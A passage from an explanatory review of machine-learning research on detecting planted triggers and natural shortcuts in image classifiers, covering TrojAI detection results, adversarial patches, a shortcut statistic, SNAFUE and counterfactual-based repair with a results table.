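In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were classified as poisoned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Such a model might contain a shortcut that works like a trigger, or the detectors might be wrong. Many of these models had undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed inputs, but this pattern didn't hold in every round.

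The evaluators optimised patches to change the predictions of clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. Large patches often worked on both kinds of model, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign, which resemble the planted triggers, were more informative. On poisoned models, some of these worked more than 80% of the time. Of those that started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same label as the trigger, and most of these also looked like the trigger.

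After the evaluators excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models were similarly vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. As a control, the evaluators replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs. These did worse, although black squares on the sign sometimes worked. Clean models therefore have real weaknesses to small patches, but an attacker could exploit these less reliably than planted triggers.

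Reese and colleagues also propose a measure for shortcuts in natural images. Suppose a classifier of aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools, and so mistakes military bases with pitches for schools. For one class, the measure compares the error rate $p = m/n$ on images with an attribute to the rate $p' = m'/n'$ on images without it:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}, \qquad p^* = \frac{m+m'}{n+n'}.$$

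If the classifier makes 20 errors on 50 bases with pitches and 10 errors on 200 bases without them, the error rates are 40% and 5%, and $S$ is about 6.8. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model's overall score is the highest $S$ across all classes and attribute changes.

Taking the highest value makes chance findings more likely. Among 1,000 independent comparisons with no real effect, the largest $S$ would typically be about 3.2, which would look convincing on its own. The measure also treats the attributes as independent. If bases with pitches tend to appear in blurrier photographs, blur rather than the pitches might cause the errors. And someone has to label the pitches first, so the measure can only confirm shortcuts that someone already suspects.

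SNAFUE, one of Casper and colleagues' feature-synthesis methods, needs no such labels. It optimises synthetic patches, searches about 265,000 natural images for ones that produce similar activations, and tests the best candidates by pasting them onto photographs. The researchers tried it on a ResNet-18 with 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected, 6.9% produced the intended wrong label on at least half of the photographs. For pairs of unrelated classes, such as clothes and traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 did.

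SNAFUE found that pasting a cat onto an envelope can make the network label the image "carton", which fits Dreyer and colleagues' cluster of cats in cartons. Their method summarises training images while SNAFUE attacks the network, so the two findings together are good evidence of a natural shortcut. But SNAFUE found only one of the competition's four secret triggers, so a search that finds some weaknesses can miss others.

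### Repairing a shortcut with counterexamples

A developer who has found a shortcut still has to remove it. Ghosh and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their bird classifier with labels for the background. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. The method uses counterfactuals, which are images altered just enough to change the classifier's answer.

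1. Take a training image and use a generative model to produce a counterfactual for another class.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another program, whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with the image's original label. If it has, give it the new label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

For example, suppose a classifier was trained on very few blond men and uses gender to recognise blond hair. When the generator is asked for a "not blond" version of a blond woman, it may produce a blond man. The teacher labels the image "blond" because the hair is still blond, and the image joins the training data. This exposes the shortcut and supplies a kind of example the data lacked.

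Bender and colleagues measured success by average group accuracy, the mean of a classifier's accuracies on four groups of images, one for each combination of class and misleading feature. Overall accuracy can hide reliance on the misleading feature. In their photographs of rat ovaries, for example, the task is to distinguish two stages of follicle by their cell layers, but later-stage follicles also tend to be larger. A classifier that used only size would be right on 82% of the 1,507 images, but its average group accuracy would be 50%, because it would misclassify every small later-stage follicle and every large early-stage one.

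| Task and misleading feature | Before | After | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling; copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer in tissue samples; hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles; size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The improvements are large, and several of the other methods had the advantage of perfect labels for the misleading feature. Counterfactuals for smiling had changed the copyright tag before the repair, but changed the facial expression after it. This suggests that the classifier had begun to use the right feature, although the averages don't show how well it did on its worst group.

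Most of the results depend on a teacher network trained on data without the planted correlation. A developer with such data could train the classifier on it directly. The researchers tested a human teacher only on the artificial squares, with a weaker correlation. The person's answers improved the classifier, while random answers reduced its accuracy to chance.

The method also depends on the generator. With a generator called DiME, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1% and accuracy on the tissue samples fell from 55.3% to 48.4%. Of the four generators the researchers compared, only the one they chose improved the classifier on all three tasks. The generator has to change the misleading feature in at least some images, because otherwise they don't reveal the shortcut and the teacher can't correct it.
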